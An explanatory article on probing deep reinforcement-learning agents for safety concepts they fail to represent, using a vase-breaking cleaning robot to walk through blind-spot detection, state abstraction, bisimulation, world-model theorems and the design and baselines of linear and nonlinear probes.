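# Probing deep reinforcement-learning agents for missing safety concepts

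## What is a missing safety concept?

A missing safety concept is a property of the world that an agent must take into account to avoid harm, but that its neural network does not represent in any form its later layers could use. The term is used in the study of deep reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Such agents play board games and video games, drive simulated cars and control robots, some better than any person. Researchers can tell little from a high score about what an agent has learned to distinguish, so they search its network for the concepts that people consider important and test whether its choices depend on them.

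### The agent and the vase

The field's standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, describes a cleaning robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. Later researchers rebuilt the scene as a grid world, a room divided into squares. In one version, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the agent can step in four directions or stay put, and it gets a reward of 1 at the goal. The vase is on the shortest path.

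The rest of this discussion uses a version of the example with a little more arithmetic. A cleaning robot works in a room of five by five squares. It starts at the left end of the middle row, and a patch of dirt lies at the right end. On some days, but not all, a vase stands in the centre square between them.

The robot is the *agent*. The *state* is the full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot and the dirt are, whether there is a vase, and whether it is whole. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. Here the robot gets 10 points for reaching the dirt and loses 1 point per move. Driving into the vase breaks it but carries no penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same numbers for a robot looking for its charging station, with a penalty of 5 for hitting a wall. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the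 agent perceives into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training searches for a policy that gives the agent as much reward as possible over time.

A *value function* gives the total reward to expect from a state onwards under a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If we set γ to 1 for simplicity, the straight route takes four moves and is worth 10 − 4 = 6, while the route around the vase takes six moves and is worth 4. Under this reward function, the robot gets two more points by breaking the vase than by going around it.

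The agent receives an *observation*, which may contain less information than the state. The observation might be a short list of coordinates or an image from a ceiling camera. It enters the network as numbers and passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and passes on the results, called its *activations*. The robot's network might have two layers of 64 activations each, followed by an output layer with one score per action. Training adjusts the weights, and nobody decides in advance what any of the 64 activations in either layer should represent.

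### Concepts and safety concepts

Researchers define "concept" in different ways. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of the self-taught game-playing program AlphaZero, notes that definitions range from a feature that people understand to an abstract idea. Its own definition requires a concept to contain useful knowledge. For example, a person who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. Work on missing concepts needs a narrower definition, because somebody has to check the network against it. Here, a concept is a property of a state that people can name and label, such as "the king is in check". For the robot, an example is "vase ahead", which means that an unbroken vase stands in the next square on its route. Anyone could go through a thousand states of the room and mark whether each one has this property.

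A safety concept is a concept that the agent must take into account to avoid harm, whether or not its reward covers it. Rewards usually leave such concepts out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, gives the example of someone who asks a robot to carry a box and also expects it not to break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into people. If the robot's objective covers only the box, it has no incentive to avoid these harms.

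What counts as harm depends on people, so the list of safety concepts is open-ended. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested it for yielding to pedestrians, but which drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks them. The paper also describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that treated the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor as dust. The problem with people lying on floors became apparent only once the product reached Asia.

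### Four places where a concept can be lost

If the robot breaks the vase, any of four different faults could be the cause, so the accident alone does not show that its network has no representation of vases.

The network may never have received any information about the vase. If the observation lists only the positions of the robot and the dirt, days with a vase and days without one produce the same input, and training cannot make the robot respond differently to them. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026) describe a real case of this kind in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*. They trained policies for a two-legged robot in a simplified simulator that represented its state with four numbers, for position and velocity, instead of the full 30. A robot standing firmly and a robot about to topple after a sharp turn can have the same four numbers, yet they need different actions.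 The researchers address this by giving the agent the history of its states and actions, which includes the sharp turn. History would not help the cleaning robot, because its earlier positions contain no information about a vase it cannot see.

In another case, the camera shows the vase but the network discards that information, so its later layers receive much the same activations with or without the vase. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found something close to this in a simulated car. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning on up to 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, with up to 127 other vehicles in the observation, and it closed 99% of the distance to its goals. They then tried to predict from its activations where the surrounding cars would be one to four seconds later. Before a collision, the signal for the nearby car grew strong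 mainly in the last ten steps (one second), too late to avoid the crash. The agent rarely crashed, so this finding is based on few collisions. The concept was also late rather than absent, though that makes little difference for braking.

A network can also represent a concept without using it. With the reward given above, a cleaning robot whose activations represent every vase perfectly would still drive straight through one in its path, because the detour would reduce its reward by two points. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly note that an agent may observe the scratch it made on a wall without anything marking the scratch as undesirable. Telling whether a concept is unrepresented or unused takes two kinds of evidence. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studies AlphaZero in the board game Hex, and tests separately whether the activations encode a concept and whether the agent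 can use it to win games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a more direct check on a network that predicts moves in a board game. Researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board but not its input, and the predicted moves then matched the altered board.

Jeon and colleagues also ran this check. When they altered the agent's representation of another car, the route they decoded from the agent's later activations changed in 37 of 58 cases, so the agent seems to use the representation once it has one. But they added an imaginary car to the agent's path in 53 of the 58 cases and corrected a real mistake in only five. They also counted changes in the decoded route, not in the car's actual motion.

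Finally, the agent may use the concept wrongly. If the vase stood beside the dirt in every training room, the network might well represent the vase but treat it as a sign of dirt, so that the robot steers towards it. Jeon and colleagues found a milder version of this in driving agents. When they removed all the other vehicles from a scene, which should make driving easier, their models left the road more often and made less progress towards the goal. The models had apparently learned to rely on traffic as a cue.

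Only the first two faults make a concept missing in the sense used here. In the other two, the network has the concept but ignores or misuses it. Each fault needs a different repair. If the agent can't observe the vase, it needs a better sensor or a fuller observation. If the camera shows the vase but the network discards that information, engineers first need to find out what in the training made the information unnecessary. If the network represents the vase but doesn't use it, the reward needs to change. If the network misuses it, the agent needs training in rooms where vases stand in many different places.

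### Blind spots

An agent can make errors because it is unable to make certain distinctions. Researchers had stated this idea precisely before they looked for it inside networks. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) considers agents that train in a simulator and then act in the real world. In its example, an agent trains in a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the agent doesn't distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

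Many real-world states map to a single simulator state. Let s be a simulator state and π(s) the action the agent has learned to take there. An *oracle*, a person or better-equipped system that perceives the true state, judges whether that action is acceptable in each real state that maps to s. If the action is unacceptable in any of them, s is a blind spot. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) later restated the problem in terms of partial observation and used an older name, perceptual aliasing, for the confusion between real states. They added that an agent's own uncertainty estimates are misleading here, because it can be highly confident where it is wrong.

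The definition treats the oracle's approvals and objections differently. Suppose the cleaning robot cannot observe vases, and the oracle watches it move right from the second square. The oracle approves on days without a vase and objects on days with one. A single objection proves that the observation "second square, dirt to the right" is a blind spot, but even a hundred approvals don't prove that it isn't, because a vase may be there the next day.

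Retraining the policy on the oracle's answers would not help, because no single action suits both kinds of day. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead train a separate model that predicts where the blind spots are, from a limited budget of answers:

1. The agent collects labels. In *corrections*, the oracle watches the agent act and interrupts when an action is unacceptable. In *demonstrations*, the oracle performs the task itself and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. Demonstrations can raise false alarms, because two different actions may both be fine.
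2. A statistical procedure, the Dawid-Skene algorithm, combines the conflicting labels for each observation. It alternates between estimating how unreliable the labels are and estimating which observations are truly blind spots.
3. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns to extend these estimates to observations for which the agent has no labels. Blind spots are rare, so the researchers repeat them in the training data and then recalibrate the classifier's threshold.
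4. When the agent acts, it asks the oracle what to do wherever the classifier predicts a blind spot.

Step 3 assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent does observe. For example, an agent with no feature for ambulances may still register that a vehicle is large and white. If vases appeared at random in a room whose other contents never changed, the classifier could learn only from the robot's position.

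One of their experiments used a variant of the game Flappy Bird, in which the agent steers a bird between pipes. The agent observes five numbers: the heights of the two pipes and the bird, the bird's speed, and its distance from the pipes. During training, flying high earned a small bonus. In the "real" version, some pipes were copper, and flying high near those lost the agent 100 points. The agent's observations did not include the pipes' material. The results below are for a lenient oracle, which flags only the mistakes that lose more points.

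| How the agent used the oracle | Reward | Share of the time it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always asked | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asked | −316.17 | 0% |
| Blind-spot model from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
| Blind-spot model from demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% |
| Blind-spot model from demonstrations, with the oracle reviewing each difference | −373.46 | 5% |

Corrections closed a little under three-fifths of the gap between never asking and always asking, with about a seventh as many questions as always asking. The last row shows that such a model can fail even with more accurate labels, since the agent there did worse than one that never asked. The oracle reviewed the early part of each flight and correctly judged the agent's different choices there harmless. The model therefore marked those states as safe, and the agent flew high without asking until it reached a danger that no demonstration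 had entered.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues computed the oracle's answers from a second agent trained on the true version of the game, so slow or inconsistent human answers did not affect these results. The method also locates errors without identifying their cause. For example, it can flag a region of low pipes without showing that copper is the reason. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) took a step towards identifying causes by using human demonstrations to find features that the person relies on and the agent lacks.

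### When no list of features exists

In the Flappy Bird experiment, we can see from the list of five inputs that the pipe's material is not among them. We can't check this way when an agent learns from camera images or a raw game board, because there is no such list. The image may well contain the vase as a few dozen pixels, but the network learns its own features from those pixels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues noted in 2018 that nobody can specify an agent's representation in advance when deep reinforcement learning produces it.

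The mapping from many real states to one simulator state also breaks down, because hardly any two states look identical to the agent. Two camera images almost never match in every pixel, if only because the light changes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested an extra step that groups similar states so that their labels can be combined. The network's activations show which states the network itself treats as similar.

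A chess program receives the full position of the pieces, but its input doesn't state whether the king is in check. The network has to compute that from the pieces, and it may not do so. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) starts from the common belief that machine-learning systems form opaque representations with little resemblance to human understanding. It tests AlphaZero because the program became superhuman without human-labelled data, so any human concept in its network would have come from play alone.

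In a sense, the camera picture always contains the information "vase ahead", since somebody could work it out from the pixels, and an early layer may pass nearly all of that information on. A concept therefore counts as missing when the network doesn't represent it in a form that later layers could use. To look for such a form, researchers train probes, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes as simple functions, typically linear, that use a network's activations to predict something people can interpret. The functions must be simple because a powerful enough model could find the vase in the raw picture without help from the robot's network.

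## Why would a trained agent fail to represent a safety concept?

Training by reward strengthens a distinction between two states only if confusing them would reduce the agent's reward. The cleaning robot receives as much reward when it breaks the vase as it would in an empty room, so training doesn't push its network to distinguish the two situations. The network may still represent the difference, because networks retain much information that is irrelevant to reward.

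### Merging states without losing reward

A *state abstraction* is a function that sorts states into groups and gives the agent only the current state's group. The agent must then choose the same action for every state in a group. A layer of a network has this effect whenever it produces the same activations for two different states.

The cost of merging two states depends on their *action values*. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, define the *Q-distance* between two states as the largest difference over all actions, and use it to choose concepts for an agent to reason with:

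D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Suppose the cleaning robot has reached the second square of the middle row. In one state the vase is directly ahead, and in the other there is no vase. The table gives the value of each action, assuming the robot acts optimally afterwards, with γ = 1 as before. In the last two columns, the broken vase jams the robot's wheels for one or three extra moves, each with the usual one-point penalty.

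| Action | No vase | Vase, no delay | Vase, one extra move | Vase, three extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Up or down | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Q-distance from "no vase" | – | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If the vase causes no delay, every action has the same value with or without it, so the Q-distance is zero and the robot loses nothing by treating the two states as one. If the vase costs one extra move, the values differ, but driving right is still the best action. If it costs three, going around is better, so a network that merged the two states would choose the wrong action in one of them.

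Even then, the difference in reward may be too small for the robot to learn from. From the starting square, driving through a vase that causes a three-move delay earns 3 points, while the detour earns 4. If a vase appears on one day in a thousand, a robot that always drives straight loses an average of 0.001 points a day.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on what an agent can lose by merging states that are close but not identical:

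V\*(s) − V_φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here V\*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and V_φ(s) is its value under the policy that looks best after the abstraction φ merges states. ε is the largest Q-distance, under the best policy, between any two states in the same group. The discount factor γ must be below 1.

The proof has three steps. Merging shifts each action value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best after merging is therefore worse than the truly best one by at most twice that amount. The agent may make this mistake at every time step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

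The bound is loose. Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. When γ is 0.99, that maximum is 100 and the bound on lost reward is 20,000ε, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.005. The informative case is ε = 0, where the agent provably loses no reward. Even then, the agent can break a vase every day, because the bound covers lost reward and not harm.

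### What the learning method changes

Whether a network merges two states that it could merge depends partly on how it learns. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks with the same hidden layers to solve a maze with six two-way choices. One used DQN, which learns action values, and the other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the policy directly. They then measured how similar each network's activations were for different pairs of positions.

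The DQN network gave similar activations to positions that were equivalent under the maze's symmetries, which in this maze also have equal value. The PPO network gave similar activations to positions with the same best action. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent by symmetry, so overlap between the two groupings can't explain the PPO result. A third method, which learns values like DQN but collects data like PPO, showed the same pattern as DQN. This suggests that the learning objective caused the difference between the networks.

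These results suggest that training a network on values encourages it to represent the vase that adds one extra move, whereas organising it around the best action does little to encourage this. However, a probe might still find the difference between activations that are similar but not identical.

When reward depends on a distinction, a high score is some evidence that the network represents it. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on small artificial tasks with a hidden state that changed by known rules, and probed their networks for that state at every step. Many networks failed the probe, but most of the failures were in agents that earned low reward. Agents that earned high reward without encoding the state were rare.

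### Discarding detail on purpose

Some researchers design agents to discard whatever has no effect on reward, because irrelevant detail slows learning. They often use *bisimulation*, a strict test of whether two states are equivalent. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. A room with a vase that can be broken without penalty is bisimilar to the same room without the vase.

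*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a training method called deep bisimulation for control. Part of the network, the encoder, turns each image into a short list of numbers. Training compares two images at a time and adjusts the encoder until the distance between their lists equals the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference between their predicted successors. Images that lead to the same rewards now and later end up close together, however different they look.

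In one experiment, the agent drove a simulated car along a highway among 20 other vehicles. Its reward increased with distance travelled and decreased with collision force and steering. After 100,000 training steps, it drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images and 107 for DeepMDP, a related method. However, its crashes were over a third more forceful than DeepMDP's.

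The encoder learned to ignore clouds and the position of the sun. It also mapped obstacles on the right to much the same region of its latent space, whether they were dark walls, bright cars or trucks. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because the difference is irrelevant to the task. But a car, unlike a wall, may have people in it, and the reward penalised only the force of the impact.

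Zhang and colleagues also prove that an exact bisimulation grouping keeps only the *causal ancestors* of the reward, meaning the variables that influence it directly or through other variables. They note that an encoder trained for walking would ignore objects that a robot might later need to pick up. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) also warns that bisimulation representations can omit features needed for control if the reward is too simple. It finds that the method of Zhang and colleagues, though designed to discard irrelevant detail, can retain noise that is predictable over time. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) uses bisimulation to suppress irrelevant visual detail in a model for planning.

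### Does broad competence require a model of the world?

A robot that could carry out many different instructions would need to know more about its surroundings than one that only fetches dirt. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim. An agent's *regret* is the gap between its expected reward and that of the best policy. An agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes which variables influence which and how strongly. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices by finding the mixtures of changes at which the best action switches.

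The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must do well under every *local* change, meaning a change made to one variable regardless of the values of the others, and under mixtures of such changes. Its decisions must also not alter the part of the environment that determines its reward. Labelling an X-ray meets this condition, but moving a chess piece does not, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such cases. The recovered model also covers only variables that causally affect the reward, so it leaves out a vase if breaking it doesn't change the reward.

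Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the restriction on decisions and consider agents that accept many different goals. A goal here can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. For each goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

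|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. For example, the agent might have to commit to an event happening either at most k times or more than k times in a series of attempts. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows how likely the event is.

If an agent always performs optimally (δ = 0) and can handle 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent might have learned that the event never happens. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn every rare transition, and many accidents are rare transitions. They also prove that an agent which pursues only immediate outcomes need not learn a world model.

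This theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the environment's rules stay fixed, and that every state is reachable from every other. A vase that nobody can mend violates the last assumption, because no sequence of actions leads from the broken vase back to the intact one. Most of the harm that safety testers worry about also violates it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent represents irreversible harm, though an agent may still do so.

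A narrow game-playing agent meets few of these conditions. AlphaZero has a single goal, winning, under one fixed set of rules. It never has to pursue another goal, such as losing a bishop and then reaching a particular pawn structure. Pawns also can't move backwards, so most positions become unreachable as a game goes on.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information the best policy for one reward carries about the environment. If every possible environment is equally likely at the outset, it carries exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For a robot in an empty room of 25 squares with four actions, that is 50 bits, just enough to write down one action for each square. A complete description of the room's dynamics would take 2,400 independent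 probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the world-model results to agents that do well only on average, act partly at random or lack a full view of the state. What an agent must know still depends on its goals, and Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A household robot with a thousand instructions might therefore know a great deal about vases if some of those instructions involve them.

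### Information that survives by accident

*Incidental retention* means that a network keeps information that training never rewarded. The clearest experiments come from image classification, not reinforcement learning. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained networks to classify one of the three properties, then used linear probes to look for the other two.

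Probes could decode all three properties before training, when the weights were still random. In one type of network, a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, the end of the stage that processes the image piece by piece. Training strengthened the property the network had to classify and weakened the others. Probes could still predict the weakened properties better than chance, though less well in later layers. Probes can also decode chess concepts from untrained networks.

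Networks that process sequences show a similar pattern. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) reports that in memory tasks, networks encoded relevant features more robustly, but irrelevant ones were still easy to decode at the moment they appeared. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a small network that compresses and reconstructs its input. They could still detect a feature inside the network after it had vanished from the output.

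A camera-equipped cleaning robot may retain some information about a vase in its early layers, even if it isn't penalised for breaking it. Simple visual properties are the most likely to survive. In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture. Whether a person is about to step into the robot's path depends on position, direction and timing, so this concept is less likely to persist by accident.

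Hermann and Lampinen also found that when two properties predicted the correct answer equally well, the networks favoured one, usually the one that was easier to decode before training. The other sometimes became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network. If every vase in the training rooms stood on a red rug, the robot could learn to steer around red rugs and never represent vases, even with a heavy penalty for breaking them.

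### What to expect before testing

For a narrow agent, testers should base their expectations mainly on how much the concept affects reward. If the concept often changes the agent's reward by a noticeable amount, and the agent scores well, testers should expect to find it unless training offered an easier cue. If the concept never affects reward, they have good reason to expect no usable representation in the later layers, though a weak trace in the early layers would not be surprising, especially if the concept is visually simple. These expectations are fairly loose because the evidence on retention comes mostly from image classifiers.

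There is more reason to expect a general agent to represent a safety concept, at least when the concept concerns common consequences of actions that the agent must predict to achieve its goals. The case is weaker for rare events, irreversible damage and facts the agent can't observe directly. The theorems of Richens and colleagues also concern what can be inferred from an agent's choices. They don't show where the network stores the knowledge or whether a simple probe could read it.

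## How does a probe test for a concept?

Researchers train a probe on the activations of the agent's network, leaving the network unchanged. To test the cleaning robot for the concept "vase ahead", they need labelled states, its network's activations in those states, and a measure of how well the probe predicts the labels. Choosing what to compare the probe's accuracy with is harder, because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the agent has learned.

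### From a definition to a trained probe

Researchers first code the concept as a function that takes a state and returns a number. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, one function returns 1 if the player to move has a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a count or a score. The researchers took many of the functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more.

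In the robot example, the simulator stores the positions of the robot and the vase, so a line of code can label every state. Scores that mix facts with judgement are harder to interpret. For example, Stockfish's "threats" score combines which threats exist with how much each one matters. A probe may predict this score badly because the network doesn't compute the threats, or because it weighs them differently from Stockfish.

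The next step is to collect states and label them. For chess, the researchers drew positions from 100,000 recorded games and removed duplicates. No such archive exists for chess on smaller boards, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, had saved versions of their agents play one another, with some noise in the choice of moves. They collected 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* constructed its Hex boards artificially, by placing a pattern on an empty board and adding random enemy pieces. For negative examples, it scattered the pattern's pieces. Positive and negative examples therefore contain the same number of pieces, so a probe can't succeed by counting them.

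The researchers then run the network on every state and record the activations at each layer. They often repeat this for several *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during training. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 blocks of layers, each with 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 output activations. The researchers who probed AlphaZero trained a separate probe for each concept, block and checkpoint. They used the same positions throughout, so any change in accuracy had to come from the network.

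Probing many layers and training checkpoints is useful because a concept may be readable in only some of them. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probed a network trained on recorded behaviour in a grid world for the hidden subgoal behind that behaviour. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers, but fell in checkpoints after 100,000 training steps.

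For a yes-or-no concept, the usual choice is a *logistic probe*. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training looks for the w and b that minimise a loss. The AlphaZero researchers used

loss = (1/N) Σ (pₙ − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

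where N is the number of training states, cₙ is the true label of state n (1 or 0), and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Textbook logistic regression replaces the squared error with the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily.

The second term is the *L1 penalty*. With 16,384 weights and as few as 50,363 training positions, a probe could fit patterns that exist only by chance. The penalty grows with the absolute size of each weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A probe that still succeeds needs only a small part of the layer, which is why Hammersborg and Strümke describe their method as a test for compact representations. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers usually choose it on a separate validation set.

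The penalty can also make a probe miss a concept that the network represents. The AlphaZero researchers give the example of a network that marks a capturable queen with an activation at the queen's square. A sparse probe may keep only the weights for squares where captures are common, and so miss capturable queens on other squares.

Finally, the researchers measure accuracy on test states that the probe has not seen. If half of these are positive, guessing gives 50%, so they rescale the result:

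score = 2 × accuracy − 1

Guessing scores 0, an accuracy of 75% scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The formula is misleading when the classes are unbalanced. If a vase were ahead in only 5% of states, a probe that always answered "no" would be 95% accurate and score 0.9. For concepts with a numerical value, researchers use r², which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one.

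### Keeping episodes apart

An *episode* is one run of the agent from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a trip across the room. States from the same episode resemble one another, so the test set should consist of whole episodes that were not used in training.

Suppose the robot drives straight across the room, passing through five states per trip, and the concept is "the room contains a vase, whole or broken". All five states then have the same label. If researchers randomly assign 80% of the individual states to training, there is only a 0.2⁴ = 0.16% chance that none of the other four states from a test state's trip is in the training set. The probe could therefore classify the test state correctly from that day's lighting, without any information about vases, but its accuracy would fall on a new day.

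*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of an agent that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, avoids this problem. It trains probes on 3,000 episodes and tests them on 1,000 others from a separate set of levels. The AlphaZero chess study split its data by position, so similar positions from the same game can fall in both the training and test sets. Removing duplicates does not prevent this, because successive positions differ by one move. Because such positions are strongly correlated, the researchers limited how many they used from each game to train AlphaZero itself.

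The effect on their chess results is probably small for most concepts. They sampled 160,000 positions for each numerical concept from 100,000 games, fewer than two per game on average. The risk is greater for a rare yes-or-no concept that persists for many moves, because a balanced dataset may take many positive examples from the same few games.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it may miss a concept that the network stores as a combination. Suppose the robot drives along the middle row in both directions. One activation is 1 when the robot faces right and −1 when it faces left. Another is 1 when the vase is to the right of the robot and −1 when it is to the left. The vase is in front of the robot whenever the two activations match. No weighted sum separates the two matching pairs from the two mismatched ones, so a linear probe gets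 at most three of the four cases right.

A nonlinear probe can get all four. Some researchers pass the activations through a small neural network with one or two hidden layers. Others use *boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain activation exceeds 0.3, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

However, it is then unclear whether the robot's network represents "vase in front" or only the two separate facts, which the probe combines. A strong probe can compute a concept that the network never did, but a weak one can miss a concept that the network stores in a complex code. Researchers disagree about which risk is worse.

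Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, give evidence against relying on linear probes. They trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce a chess position from 768 numbers to 32. During training, they probed both the compressed layer and the reconstruction for whether White had a queen. The linear probe's accuracy levelled off and then fell in the compressed layer, but kept rising or stayed at 100% in the reconstruction. The reconstruction is computed entirely from the 32 numbers, so they must have contained the information about the queen throughout. A neural-network probe with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units detected it more accurately. Pálsson and Björnsson call the set-up somewhat contrived, and most layers compress their input far less. Still, the result shows that later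 layers can use information that a linear probe can't find.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, report a possible case of the opposite danger, in which the probe works out the concept itself. They probed ELMo, a language network, for parts of speech. Their neural-network probe often mislabelled words like "Systems" in company names as plural proper nouns, a mistake their linear probe made less often. They suspect that the stronger probe detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and then combined them. They don't rule out neural-network probes, because these were more accurate on a harder task, predicting which word in a sentence depends on which, even after tuning to limit memorisation.

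More recent studies often train both linear and nonlinear probes and compare them, although most of this work concerns language and image networks. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a large gap between the two as a sign that the network stores the information nonlinearly. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes raised accuracy but did not change the conclusions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which the choice mattered more, because a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure better than linear ones in several languages.

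When a linear probe fails, a stronger probe can show whether it failed because it was linear. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that linear probes of an image network made larger errors on the more intense cases in the physical data. Errors on those cases were still much larger than on the others when the researchers used a two-layer network or a small transformer as the probe, so a lack of probe capacity doesn't explain the failure. A stronger probe can also do worse than a linear one. In one test in *Refit the Probe* (2026), the linear probe scored 56.0% and the neural-network probe scored 52.5%.

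*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes a principle for choosing among nonlinear probes: a family of probes should work equally well on two networks that do the same computation with different activations. Two networks can differ in this way if, for instance, one rotates or stretches the other's activations and its next layer reverses the change. Ordinary linear probes meet this requirement, and so do probes that also use products of pairs of activations, which would solve the robot example above. Probes with an L1 penalty do not, because a rotation can spread a concept from one activation over many.

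Another alternative is the *sparse autoencoder*, which represents a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which probes on these features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines.

### Baselines

An accuracy of 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the same probe is under other conditions. Each baseline below changes one part of the procedure. If the real probe is clearly more accurate than a baseline, the explanation in the last column is less likely to account for its accuracy.

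| Baseline | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The probe receives the observation instead of activations | The concept was already easy to read from the observation |
| Untrained network | The network has random weights | The network's architecture makes the concept readable without training |
| Shuffled labels | Each state gets a random label | The procedure has a fault, such as leaked test data |
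| Random-label control task | Each recurring item gets a fixed random label | The probe memorises items |
| Scrambled board | The cells move but the true labels stay | The probe works out the concept from the cells' contents, whatever their arrangement |

The raw input is a useful baseline because a layer can only make information from the observation easier to extract. If a linear probe already succeeds on the observation, success on a later layer doesn't show that the agent has learned anything.

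A probe can be more accurate on a network's activations than on the raw input even if the network hasn't learned the concept. AlphaZero's network turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations per block, and even random combinations of the inputs give a linear probe more features to use. Hammersborg and Strümke could decode two of their four concepts from their larger agent before it had played a game. They suspect this was due to its size and its skip connections, which carry activations forward past some of the layers. Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from features that exist without training. But Pálsson and Björnsson found that subtracting the untrained network's accuracy did not help them predict how much a concept mattered to playing strength.

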